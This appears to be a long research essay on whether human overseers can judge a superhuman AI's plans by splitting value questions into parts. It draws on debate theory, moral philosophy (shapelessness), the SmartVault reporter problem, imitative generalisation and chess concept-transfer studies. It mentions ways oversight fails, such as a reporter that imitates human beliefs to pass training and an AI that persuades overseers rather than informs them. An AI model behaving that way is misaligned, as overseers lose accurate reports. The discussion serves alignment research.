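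AI judges seem to combine traits into an overall rating more consistently than people do. *What makes the whole?* (2026) reports that scores for separate traits accounted for between 76% and 93% of the variation in language models' overall ratings of summaries, dialogues and essays. But the models' ranking of the traits by importance was almost unrelated to the human ranking, with agreement between −0.07 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The design of the scoring guide explained 17 times as much of the variation in how models combined traits as the choice of model did. So trait scores can explain most of an AI's overall rating even when the AI doesn't weigh the traits as people do.

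### Disagreements without a false premise

In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most real disagreements don't have the structure that such trees require. He explains why he always rejects grant applications for software that maps arguments as premises and conclusions. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if everyone accepts it, that doesn't settle whether lockdowns are bad, which depends on how large the damage is, what other harm lockdowns do, how much good they do and how to compare harms to different people. Someone can also reject the whole calculation because they think lockdowns violate civil rights whatever the benefits.

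Alexander thinks adding boxes to the map doesn't solve this, because it encourages people to look for one broken link when disagreements rarely come from a false fact or a named fallacy. He once took part in a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest it came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument that AI could improve explosively, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly, as they usually do, and neither group had made an identifiable mistake.

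Jamie Joyce, who runs the Society Library, a non-profit that maps public debates, gives the best reply in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*. She says that Alexander's list of further questions is the map. Each question gets its own place, with its own evidence and objections, and more than 20 kinds of link can connect them, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable". Her team's map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, has 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, and took about 8,000 hours of research. She made it for people such as a council member who has to vote tomorrow and hasn't read the research. She doesn't expect it to settle quarrels. Readers of Astral Codex Ten added that a shared map helps people remember a long argument and see exactly where they differ, such as over how bad a certain outcome would be.

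Joyce is right that Alexander's example shows only that small maps are inadequate. A large map can keep an overseer from forgetting a consideration, which is very useful when a plan has thousands of effects. But she shares his view that people often disagree about how to frame a question or weigh different kinds of evidence, and she leaves the choice of weights to whoever uses the map.

Debate between AIs is seriously limited if people can agree on every part of a value question and still disagree about the whole. Suppose two overseers agree about everything the tiny machines would do, including how many diseases they would cure and which decisions people would no longer make. One overseer thinks the cures are worth the loss of independence, and the other doesn't. An opposing debater could check every leaf answer and find no errors, and the overseers would still have to judge the plan as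 a whole.

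## What if the distinction that matters exists only in the new ontology?

Two overseers who disagree about whether cures are worth a loss of independence at least know what they disagree about. But an AI might also distinguish between two futures that look identical to people, and the difference might decide whether a plan is acceptable. How much it helps to split the question depends on whether that difference ever shows in human terms:

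- **Delayed difference:** the futures look the same now, but people will later notice a difference that they can describe.
- **Scattered difference:** people can understand every fact involved, but the difference is a pattern across very many facts, and no single fact reveals it.
- **Hidden difference:** the futures never differ in any way that human concepts can describe.

### When the difference shows later

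Researchers studying how to find human concepts inside an AI imagined a robotic surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. All the dog's organs work, but the molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, and a mirrored body can't live on any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would take home a dog that looked healthy, watch it starve, and be unable to learn why from the autopsy.

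Decomposition can deal with this. People can ask in everyday words, "Will the dog be able to live on ordinary food?", and an AI that understands the chemistry can predict the answer. Christiano had this kind of case in mind when he argued that people can judge strange events by their understandable consequences.

Decomposition can't guarantee that anybody asks the question that matters. An owner might ask whether the organs are sound, whether the wounds have healed and whether the dog is in pain, get reassuring answers to all three, and still miss a fatal problem. Asking about outcomes is safer than asking about causes, because someone who asks whether the dog will be alive in a year doesn't have to guess what might kill it.

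### When the difference is spread over many facts

Suppose people's orders reach the tiny machines through three relays, and each relay either passes an order on unchanged or reverses it. Nobody can test the whole chain before the plan begins. The machines obey an order if an even number of relays reverse it, and do the opposite if the number is odd.

| Does relay A reverse orders? | Does relay B? | Does relay C? | What the machines do |
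|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Obey |
| No | No | Yes | The opposite |
| No | Yes | No | The opposite |
| No | Yes | Yes | Obey |
| Yes | No | No | The opposite |
| Yes | No | Yes | Obey |
| Yes | Yes | No | Obey |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The opposite |

Someone who learns that A and B both reverse orders still has two rows left, one with each result. Any other two answers also leave one row with each result. If each relay is as likely to reverse orders as not, a person who knows about only two of them can't predict the result better than chance. With 99 relays, a person who knows about only 98 can't either.

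This is the parity rule from the theory of debate. If people know the rule, they can still decompose the question by having a separate judge examine each relay and others combine the answers two at a time, so nobody has to think about the whole chain. But a single mistake reverses the final answer. If 99 judges are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only 57% of the time.

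The rule is much harder to discover by looking at the parts. Relay A reverses orders in two of the four rows where the machines obey and in two of the four where they don't, so anyone who studied it alone would conclude that it makes no difference. Studying the relays in pairs wouldn't help either. A person who could judge whole chains would learn the rule quickly. If a chain had 20 relays and an unknown subset of them mattered, 21 judgments would identify that subset, one on the chain with no reversals and one on each chain with a single reversal. But the tree was supposed to make judging whole chains unnecessary.

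Parity is an extreme model of value, and few things that people care about behave like it. One more kindness doesn't normally make a good life bad, with the next making it good again. A milder pattern, such as a small shift in people's choices, is easier to find. Suppose the machines raise the chance that people choose one of two options from 50% to 51%. Over 100 choices, this adds one choice on average, which is too few to notice because chance alone typically shifts the total by about five. Over 100,000 choices, it adds 1,000, while chance typically shifts the total by about 160. To detect the shift, each leaf judge only has to report what one person chose, and somebody has to count the reports.

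Between these extremes, the machines could make two people's choices match while each person's choices still looked random. People would notice only if they compared the right pair. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. An AI could search them and show people the few comparisons that matter, and people could then check those. So decomposition can help people confirm a scattered difference once someone has pointed out the pattern, but it gives them little help in finding it.

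### Is there always a rule for combining the parts?

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about reasons. A combinatorial function takes all the reasons for and against an action and returns a verdict, much like the aggregation rule in a tree of questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Selim Berker's argument that particularists, who deny that morality consists of principles, are committed to the view that nobody could state this function in a finite number of words. Berker objects that it is then unclear what they mean by saying that a fact "counts in favour" of an action.

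Particularists often start from holism about reasons, which Dancy defends. The relays behave similarly, since whether a reversal helps depends on all the others, yet the rule fits in one sentence. Opponents of particularism argue that moral reasons can likewise depend on context in a regular way.

Even if there were no finite rule, a person might still judge each case by skill, as an experienced nurse might recognise distress without a checklist. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that such skill is possible only if the moral world is regular enough to learn. Some of their critics accept that moral skill may fail in completely new circumstances. The overseer of the tiny machines faces such circumstances, so the overseer's skill may fail too.

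### Value words without a value-free pattern

A more radical possibility is that there is no pattern to find unless one already has the value concept. John McDowell raised this possibility in 1981, and it became known as the shapelessness thesis. Väyrynen defines it in *Shapelessness in Context* as the claim that the things a value word applies to share no real similarity that someone could describe in independently understandable, value-free terms. If so, even careful study of the world wouldn't reveal such a similarity.

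Cruelty is a common example. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't being cruel. Refusing a child chocolate may be cruel, but it may be kind if it's for the sake of her teeth, and giving it to her may be kinder still if somebody has just hurt her feelings. More details could keep changing the verdict indefinitely.

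McDowell doesn't deny that value depends on the facts. If two acts were alike in every value-free respect, either both would be cruel or neither would. His point is that the facts that make acts cruel may form a group only for someone who understands cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out his argument in steps:

1. If a value word were a value-free description with an attitude added, an outsider could learn the description alone and predict how the community would use the word.
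2. An outsider who can't see the point of the community's values couldn't do this.
3. So the word can't be separated into a value-free description and an attitude.

For example, an outsider with no grasp of a community's sexual morality would fail to predict what its members will call "lewd." If shapelessness explains this failure, a tree with only value-free leaf questions could produce every fact about an act correctly, and the overseer still couldn't use any rule written in the same vocabulary to determine whether the act was cruel. Somebody in the tree would have to use the concept of cruelty. This is easy to arrange with human concepts, because a leaf question can be "Was that cruel?"

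### Objections to shapelessness

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that people learn value words from a limited number of examples and then apply them correctly to new cases. People must therefore, they argue, have picked up something the cases have in common, even if it is a complicated list of alternatives. If cruel acts shared no pattern that could be described in value-free terms, it would be incredible that people agree so well about which acts are cruel.

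Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, collects several replies. Psychological experiments suggest that people learn many concepts from typical examples rather than from a feature all the examples share, which would explain why they recognise a robin as a bird faster than a penguin. People also reason with rules of thumb that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". McDowell's own explanation is that people who use a word the same way share a way of life, including a sense of what is funny, outrageous or similar to what. Tsu adds that people consistently call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", although the two minerals differ in structure and chemistry. Whether they count as similar depends on how one measures similarity.

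Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka explain the outsider's failure differently. Perhaps calling a distribution "just" means that it is good because of certain features of how it shares things out, without specifying those features. An outsider could understand this and still be unable to predict which distributions the community calls just, because they don't know which features the community thinks are good. Description and evaluation would then be separate parts of the meaning, and the outsider's failure would not be evidence of shapelessness.

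Väyrynen objects that nobody has given a direct argument for the thesis, and that the boldest conclusion he has seen defended is that it may be true for all we know. He also argues that shapelessness isn't specific to values. People probably can't say what all painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain, and biologists classify body structures in ways that don't correspond exactly to genes or molecules. Defenders of the thesis expect much more to follow from it. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks concepts like cruelty can't be separated into parts must accept shapelessness, and with it particularism.

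### From one ontology to another

Väyrynen's objection weakens the claim that values are special, but it broadens the overseer's problem. If even "painful" can't be defined in other terms, many ordinary human words may have no definition in an AI's terms, and many of the AI's words none in ours. Suppose the AI classifies a conversation, a traffic jam and a wedding as all having a property K. Leaf judges could confirm what happened at each event, but they couldn't say whether the next event will have K, because the list has no pattern in human terms.

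Philosophers discuss the thesis as a claim about what is possible in principle. For an overseer, it makes little practical difference whether K has no definition or one that runs to a billion pages. Wentworth considers both possibilities in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an essay about the views of the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. For simplicity, he imagines an AI that couldn't store a faithful translation of human concepts into its own terms because the translation would be too long. Such an AI couldn't even follow instructions reliably, since it couldn't represent what the words mean. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about such alien ontologies at 10–20%, and thinks it more likely that most human concepts translate fairly well.

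In a reply, Yudkowsky expects an AI to have recognisable thoughts about electrons, because electrons are part of the environment. He expects much larger differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind of the person using them. "Easy to understand" is one, since what counts as easy depends on who has to understand it. Another participant named having good experiences and having some control over one's own future as two human values that seem reflective in this sense. The root question about the tiny machines concerns control over one's own future.

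A third participant replied that an AI needs to represent what people want in order to predict them well, so human values should appear somewhere in its model. That is plausible for situations people already understand, but it gives less reason to expect the model to represent what they would want in situations they have no concepts for.

A richer ontology might also help. If similarity depends on how one measures it, as with jade, acts that seem unrelated when described in value-free human terms might follow a simple pattern in that ontology. The AI might then classify cruelty more consistently than people do, although people would have to check its verdicts one at a time.

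### When the difference never shows

Suppose engineers can use tiny machines to build a new kind of computer, and there are two ways to do it. Both designs will always do the same work and give the same answers. But according to the AI's theory of minds, one design has a property, M, that the other lacks, and M is relevant to whether things can go well or badly for the computer itself. No human concept of mind includes M or anything like it.

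Decomposition can help people answer many related questions. They could judge what the computers are for, how many there would be and how much more the design without M would cost. If they trusted the AI's description, they could ask whether M also occurs in dogs or in sleeping people. But no combination of these answers determines whether it would be wrong to run a billion computers with M. If the AI describes both futures only in human terms, people using the tree can't distinguish them, just as they couldn't distinguish the idle state from the bias state.

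People could try to avoid the question by choosing the design without M. This is sensible if that design is nearly as good in other respects and M is something like a capacity to suffer. If M is closer to a capacity for joy, they might give up something very valuable. They would also need to know that M exists, so the AI would have to mention a distinction nobody had asked about.

Whether there is a right answer depends on what values are about, and philosophers and AI researchers have given four main kinds of answer.

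### Are values confined to human models?

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values are defined inside people's models of the world. People want the world to be a certain way, and don't merely want to believe that it is. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that rarely makes the news. The person would want to avoid that world, but if the pictures don't show the killing, they will rank it as highly as the others. If a few pictures do show mass graves and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn that they want genocides kept out of the news.

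But someone may also want ghosts to be happy. There are no ghosts, so nothing in the world could satisfy this wish. Wentworth calls it a "type error" to talk about values being satisfied outside the model that defines them, like giving a temperature to a program that handles text. An AI that used people's own model would inherit its mistakes, but a better model might contain nothing that their values apply to. Some concepts do carry over. Even an alien would notice that examining one tree tells you about other trees, so "tree" refers to a real pattern.

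One could conclude that M is irrelevant because human values don't depend on anything that no human model has a variable for. In that case, either the two designs are equally good or the question of which is better has no answer.

Wentworth doesn't draw this conclusion, and his other examples count against it. He says that people value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about. *The pointers problem distilled*, a summary of the idea, extends this to beings that nobody knows exist. Whether people already care about M therefore depends largely on what the word "suffering" points to. If it points to a pattern in animal brains that also occurs in computers with M, people who care about suffering already care about M, though they can't describe it. If it points to something that only animals have, they may not.

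Wentworth notes that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern person's model of the world. If so, the simple version of the view also implies that nothing about genetic engineering could have mattered to that person, which seems strange.

### Extending a concept by choice

Perhaps old concepts don't determine how to judge some new cases, and people have to decide. A participant in a discussion of the pointers problem imagined someone who justifies almost all their values by the wish to make their ancestors happy, and who then learns that the ancestors' spirits don't exist. This person could drop those values, keep them without the justification, or reinterpret "making ancestors happy" as something more abstract. They can't work out which to do just from knowing that there are no spirits.

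Physics has a less emotional example. In Newton's theory, an object's mass is the same for every observer, and multiplying it by the object's velocity gives its momentum. In Einstein's theory, no single quantity does both. Proper mass, m, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, which gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity, is

m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. For the Earth in its orbit, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. At 60% of the speed of light, they differ by 25%.

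The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that there is no fact of the matter about whether Newtonians meant relativistic mass or rest mass by "mass". As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, the word partially referred to both.

Later physicists largely settled the matter by usage, not by discovering that Newton had meant proper mass. *On the concept of mass in relativity* (Brown, 2007) reports that "mass" has increasingly come to mean proper mass, partly because of standard practice in particle physics and partly because of arguments about which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners.

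Not all philosophers accept that old terms are so indefinite. *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat 2025) proposes testing whether a term in physics refers to anything by asking whether its referent can be specified within the range where the theory is accurate. Newton's "mass" may pass this test. But the two kinds of mass are almost the same at the speeds where Newton's theory is accurate, so the test may not settle which one to follow at higher speeds. Similarly, even if "suffering" refers to something definite in animals, that may not settle what to say about M.

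The definition of death is an example of such a choice where lives depend on the answer. For most of history, doctors could rely on heartbeat and breathing, because a person whose brain had stopped working soon lost both. Mechanical ventilators made it possible for both to continue after the brain had stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that permanent loss of brain function should also count as death. As US states changed their laws one by one, the same patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another. All 50 states eventually recognised brain death.

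People could agree on whether a patient's heart was beating, whether the patient could breathe unaided and whether the brain would recover, and still disagree about whether the patient was dead. Practical concerns were part of the background to the new definition. *A change of heart and a change of mind* (1997) looks for the interests behind it in the committee's files and in the proceedings of a conference on the ethics of organ transplantation. The dispute continued after the law changed. De Georgia writes in *History of brain death as death* that countries around the world have accepted brain death but that many of the controversies remain unsettled. Harvard Medical School's *Bob Truog in Harvard Gazette on Brain Death* describes how the family of Jahi McMath, a girl in California, contested her diagnosis for nearly five years.

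Decomposition can help here in a way that it can't when the question is purely factual. People can replace "Is this patient dead?" with questions about the decisions that depend on it: may doctors switch off the ventilator, may surgeons remove organs, and may the family inherit? Someone might answer yes to some of these and no to others, and a society could set a separate rule for each without agreeing on what death is.

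People could do the same for computers with M by asking whether they may copy them, sell them or switch them off. But doctors could explain to anyone what a ventilator does and what brain death involves. People deciding about M wouldn't understand what they were choosing between, and the computers, which might be harmed by a wrong choice, would have no say.

### Facts that a better theory would reveal

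Moral realists such as Richard Boyd think that moral words can refer to real properties whose nature people discover gradually, as they do in science. People talked about water long before chemists discovered that the word had referred to H₂O all along. Similarly, "x is good" could turn out to be equivalent to some value-free description that nobody could have found by thinking about the word. If so, shapelessness is false, and the question of whether computers with M can suffer may have an answer that nobody has the concepts to state yet.

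The fact that M is never observed doesn't count against this view. Water in a galaxy that nobody will ever observe is still water, because it is the same substance as the water here. If M is the property that makes pain bad in animals, it could make things bad for the computers too, whatever people think.

The view is less helpful if M is new. Human words got their meanings from contact with people and animals, and it is unclear how "welfare" could already refer to a property its users have never encountered. Scientists also sometimes find that one word covers two things, as with "jade". A complete theory might show that "suffering" covers several properties in animals, and that M closely resembles one of them but hardly resembles the others. People would then still have to choose whether to count M as suffering.

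Even if there is a fact about whether M matters morally, an overseer has to learn it from somebody. A tree could divide the scientific work, with some people checking the AI's experiments on animals and others checking its calculations. But the step from those results to "M matters morally" would still rest on a theory only the AI understood.

### Leaving the question to later people

The fourth answer is that better informed people should decide. A participant in the discussion of ancestors suggested that an AI should find out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and then use the adjusted concepts. An advantage is that nobody has to settle now whether people who reflect would be discovering a fact or making a choice. Another participant thought that designers shouldn't impose a general method for matching old concepts to new ones, because people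 also have preferences about how to match them.

This explains why someone might trust a person with the question more than a program. For example, a digital copy of a person might study the AI's model for years and then report whether the diamond in the vault is "still there" after its atoms have become something unfamiliar. To answer, the copy has to extend the old concept to fit the new physics. Other people can rely on its answer to the extent that they share the copy's values, because it will then extend the concept in a way that suits their purposes.

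But reflection may lead to different conclusions depending on where it starts and who guides it. If one group of later people decides that M matters and another decides that it doesn't, both might have reasoned well. They also need to learn the concept of M before they can reflect on it.

### Where would the information about values come from?

The researchers who imagined the mirrored dog found a puzzle in the hope that an AI could do this stretching automatically. They were responding to the SmartVault problem, in which people want an honest answer to whether a diamond is still there. They supposed that someone had invented a method that learns to answer such a question from cases that people can judge perfectly. The method has to meet two conditions:

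- **Safety:** it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- **Generalisation:** it answers "yes" in at least one case beyond those that people could judge.

Under these conditions, any new "yes" must be correct, so people can add that case to the training examples and run the method again. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases and people can judge 100 of them. If the method succeeds each time, then after at most 900 rounds it will have found every remaining "yes", and people will know that the answer in all other cases is "no". This requires every round to have an AI model whose internal workings contain what the method needs, and the researchers didn't prove that such a model would always exist.

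If the process keeps going, it will eventually reach cases that people have no settled view about. Mirroring a diamond doesn't change anything people want from it, so it is still "in the vault". Mirroring a dog kills it, so it is no longer "healthy" in the sense that its owner cares about. To treat these cases differently, the method needs information about what people want from diamonds and dogs. It could instead give no answer when a change is too strange, but then it needs a way to identify such changes. Moving a dog across the room is harmless and mirroring it isn't, although both are simple geometric operations. By assumption, the training examples contained only plain factual answers, such as whether a diamond was in a vault, so they don't explain where the information about values would come from.

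The researchers suspect that no such method can exist, but they found no formal contradiction and say their argument may be mistaken. Readers suggested several solutions. One objected that the argument starts with questions that have clear answers and ends with questions whose meaning is disputed, and that excluding the unclear questions removes the puzzle. Another said that the method could answer "ambiguous", and that a cautious planner could then choose only plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. That policy is good for diamonds if the method can tell which cases are ambiguous. It is less useful for M if every practical plan involves new computers of one kind or the other.

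The information might also come from the AI's model of the world, which includes people and what they want, even if the training questions never mention values. De Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* calls the general task the value generalization problem, because people care about much more than their actions reveal and an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that human values have a generative structure, which would let an AI infer some of them from others. If he is right, an AI could infer many values from a few value judgements, but it would still need those few to start from.

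The same puzzle arises when a tree of questions has a value question at its root and only factual questions at its leaves. The information about values must then come from the choice of questions or from the rule that combines the answers. People can supply this information for delayed and scattered differences, because they know that starving is bad for a dog and that they want machines to obey orders. Nobody can supply it for M without first learning what M is. Until then, the tree can only return the AI's guess about what people would say if they understood M.

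## Can people learn the new concepts instead?

An AI that knows what M is could try to teach it to people, so that they could eventually judge the whole question instead of its parts. Ordinary education works this way. Someone who has never heard of bacteria can't tell whether a well is safe to drink from, but can learn to in a few weeks. It is less clear that people could learn the concepts of a superhuman ontology, or that their values would stay intact as they learned.

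### A textbook chosen by how well it predicts

Imitative generalisation is Christiano's proposal for producing such lessons automatically. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes explains it with photographs of dogs. Some people who can't identify dog breeds have a set of photos labelled by breed, and they want to label a second set. Every husky in the first set is standing on snow, but some huskies in the second are standing on grass. An ordinary image classifier might learn to label a photo "husky" whenever there is a lot of white in the bottom half, a rule that fits the first set but fails on the second.

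Imitative generalisation looks for a text that would enable people to label the photos:

1. People compare sample texts and say which is more plausible. A model learns to imitate these judgements.
2. People read a sample text, look at a photo and estimate how likely each breed is if the text is right. Another model learns to imitate these estimates.
3. A search program uses both models to find the text with the highest score.
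4. People label the new photos with the help of the winning text, and a model learns to label photos as they do.

The score of a text z is

log prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where prior(z) is how plausible people find the text, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they give to the correct label yᵢ for photo xᵢ after reading it.

Suppose there are 100 labelled photos and two candidate texts. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other gives the rule about white pixels. If people give each correct label a probability of 90% with either text, the two texts fit the photos equally well. People find the pixel rule 1,000 times less plausible, so the description of the dog is the better candidate overall. But if people gave each correct label a probability of 99% with the pixel rule, it would fit better by a factor of (0.99/0.90)¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, which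 would outweigh its lower plausibility. Evidence can therefore overrule people's expectations. People could not learn anything surprising otherwise, but it also means that they can learn something false from an unrepresentative set of photos.

The SmartVault's reporter could pass its training by imitating what people believe. Imitative generalisation makes use of that tendency, because the people it imitates have read the text and so know more. It also differs from asking an AI to explain its predictions, since the explanation may have little to do with how the AI reached them. In imitative generalisation, people have to predict from the text, so a text that leaves out something crucial gets a low score.

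For the tiny machines, the data could be records of trials, and the text could be a textbook about the machines. If readers could predict the results of trials that the search hadn't used, they would probably have learned something real about the machines.

### What a text can't carry, and what it can get away with

Barnes calls imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and a later review, *Notes on Learning the Prior*, also says that many details still needed work. One problem is that a text with everything an image classifier knows would be extremely long, and people might never finish it. Barnes hopes that amplification or debate could help by providing a trustworthy assistant that reads the text and shows people the relevant parts. In an interview with Filan (2021), she also discussed how imitative generalisation could add to debate. Teaching people the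 new concepts therefore doesn't remove the need for decomposition, and an assistant that picks the wrong passages could mislead people as badly as one that picks the wrong subquestions.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the dog photos from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to calculate where the edges are in each image, pixel by pixel. It would be much easier to give this person a neural network with notes on its parts, such as which neuron detects dog ears. They could then find out which detectors respond to a photo without knowing how the detectors work.

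The notes might be wrong, since a snow detector labelled "husky detector" would do just as well on the first set of photos. But someone who saw that this detector responded to snow and got no input from the detectors for ears, tail or fur would have good reason to doubt the label. Researchers at OpenAI built a collection of pictures showing what individual neurons respond to, and learned a lot about dog breeds by playing with it. But people are very good at seeing, and Barnes finds it much less clear how to help them understand what a network knows about protein folding.

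The method also relies on people's sense of what is plausible. People are bad at estimating the probability of even simple claims, and a textbook contains thousands of claims that depend on each other. A search through a vast number of texts will also favour those that sound plausible.

The data protect people only against false claims that affect predictions. Suppose one chapter of the textbook explains which computers have M, and another argues that M is a kind of suffering. The first chapter has to fit the records. If the second makes no difference to what anyone would predict, the records can't count against it, and the search will choose whichever version people find most convincing, even if that version is wrong about what matters.

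### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from a superhuman AI comes from chess. AlphaZero is a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from its network and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title.

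The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they represented as a list of numbers, v. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. If z⁺ is the network's activity during the chosen line and z⁻ its activity during a worse one, they looked for the simplest v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Roughly, the chosen line had to contain more of the concept than the alternatives. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

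This produced many candidates, most of them useless for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions involving a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also required that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. These two filters removed more than 98% of the candidates.

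Each grandmaster then tried to solve 12 to 16 puzzles, four for each concept. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

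In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into moving a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which later let AlphaZero give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the sacrifice would have lost. Someone who judged the bishop's detour on its own would probably have considered it a waste of time.

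The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples alone, without names or descriptions, which avoids the difficulty of putting the knowledge into words. Schut and colleagues later tried to describe some of the concepts, but they acknowledge that their descriptions may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

With only four players, the study is a proof of concept. The players might have improved because they had learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers ruled out a similar explanation for the earlier version of AlphaZero by also teaching it with random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. These players were also among the top 0.004% in the world. If only a few specialists could learn what M is, everyone else would have to take their word for it.

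More capable systems may be harder to learn from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) searched a grandmaster-level chess network for human ideas such as control of the centre. They detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength.

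The chess study has a more basic limit as evidence about values. It counted a move as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it. That is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero is the better player and the rules determine who has won, whatever the players have been taught. But if overseers came to share an AI's view of M after its lessons, that could mean that they understood M, or only that the AI had persuaded them.

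### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues for giving machine concepts new names, because familiar words encourage people to see familiar things. For example, a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that the network's version of sentiment probably differs from ours. An overseer could take the same precaution with "control" by treating it as a foreign word whenever the AI uses it, until someone has checked that the AI's meaning matches ours.

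Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe any new concept in the words they already have, but think such descriptions would often be too cumbersome to use. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form words like "courthouse". They also stress that a new word helps only if the learner could grasp the concept with help. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become more capable.

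A second paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested how well models can explain new words. The researchers added a word to a language model by training only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of the concept. They then asked the model what the word meant, put its explanation into a prompt, and measured whether the explanation had the word's intended effect.

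Some explanations passed this test but made no sense to people. A model that had learned a word for single-sentence answers gave "lack" as a synonym. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports that asking for a "lack answer" did make the replies much shorter. So an explanation can be accurate enough to control a model without teaching people anything. To find out whether people have learned a concept, researchers have to test them on new examples, as Schut and colleagues did.

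### What mathematicians could learn from alien proofs

The AI mathematics of autumn 2026 suggests that experts can quickly start to make sense of unfamiliar constructions. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find nearly optimal solutions to many problems. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could already say that its proof relied on a recursive code different from the familiar "long code" and "short code". She called it "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. On 26 October OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain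 logic problems. Within two days, two researchers had posted versions of the proof meant to be simple, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

Both results came with formal proofs that a computer could check, so the experts had good reason to believe there was something correct to understand. A computer can check such a proof even when nobody can read it. In November AI models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of code, as Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take about 200 days.

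People can check a proof without understanding it. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, notes the concern that the AI proofs released by OpenAI provide no insight. The problem is older than AI. Lance Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that as a student in 1985 he checked every step of a difficult proof about logic circuits. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none, and he understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof. Mathematicians can wait to understand a result because it can still be safe to use in the meantime.

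Value questions have no such check. A formal proof starts from definitions and assumptions, and a computer can confirm only that the conclusion follows from them. An AI could write a flawless proof that computers with M can suffer, based on a definition of suffering that includes M. People would still have to decide whether to accept that definition, which was the original question.

### When the lesson changes the learner

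Lessons can change someone's verdict on a plan without changing what they care about. A person who learns that the tiny machines ignored orders in two trials may turn against the plan because they always wanted people to be able to stop the machines. A new concept can do the same. Someone who learns the word "gaslighting" may realise that their partner has been doing it for years. They already objected to being deceived about their own memories, but the word helped them recognise that it was happening.

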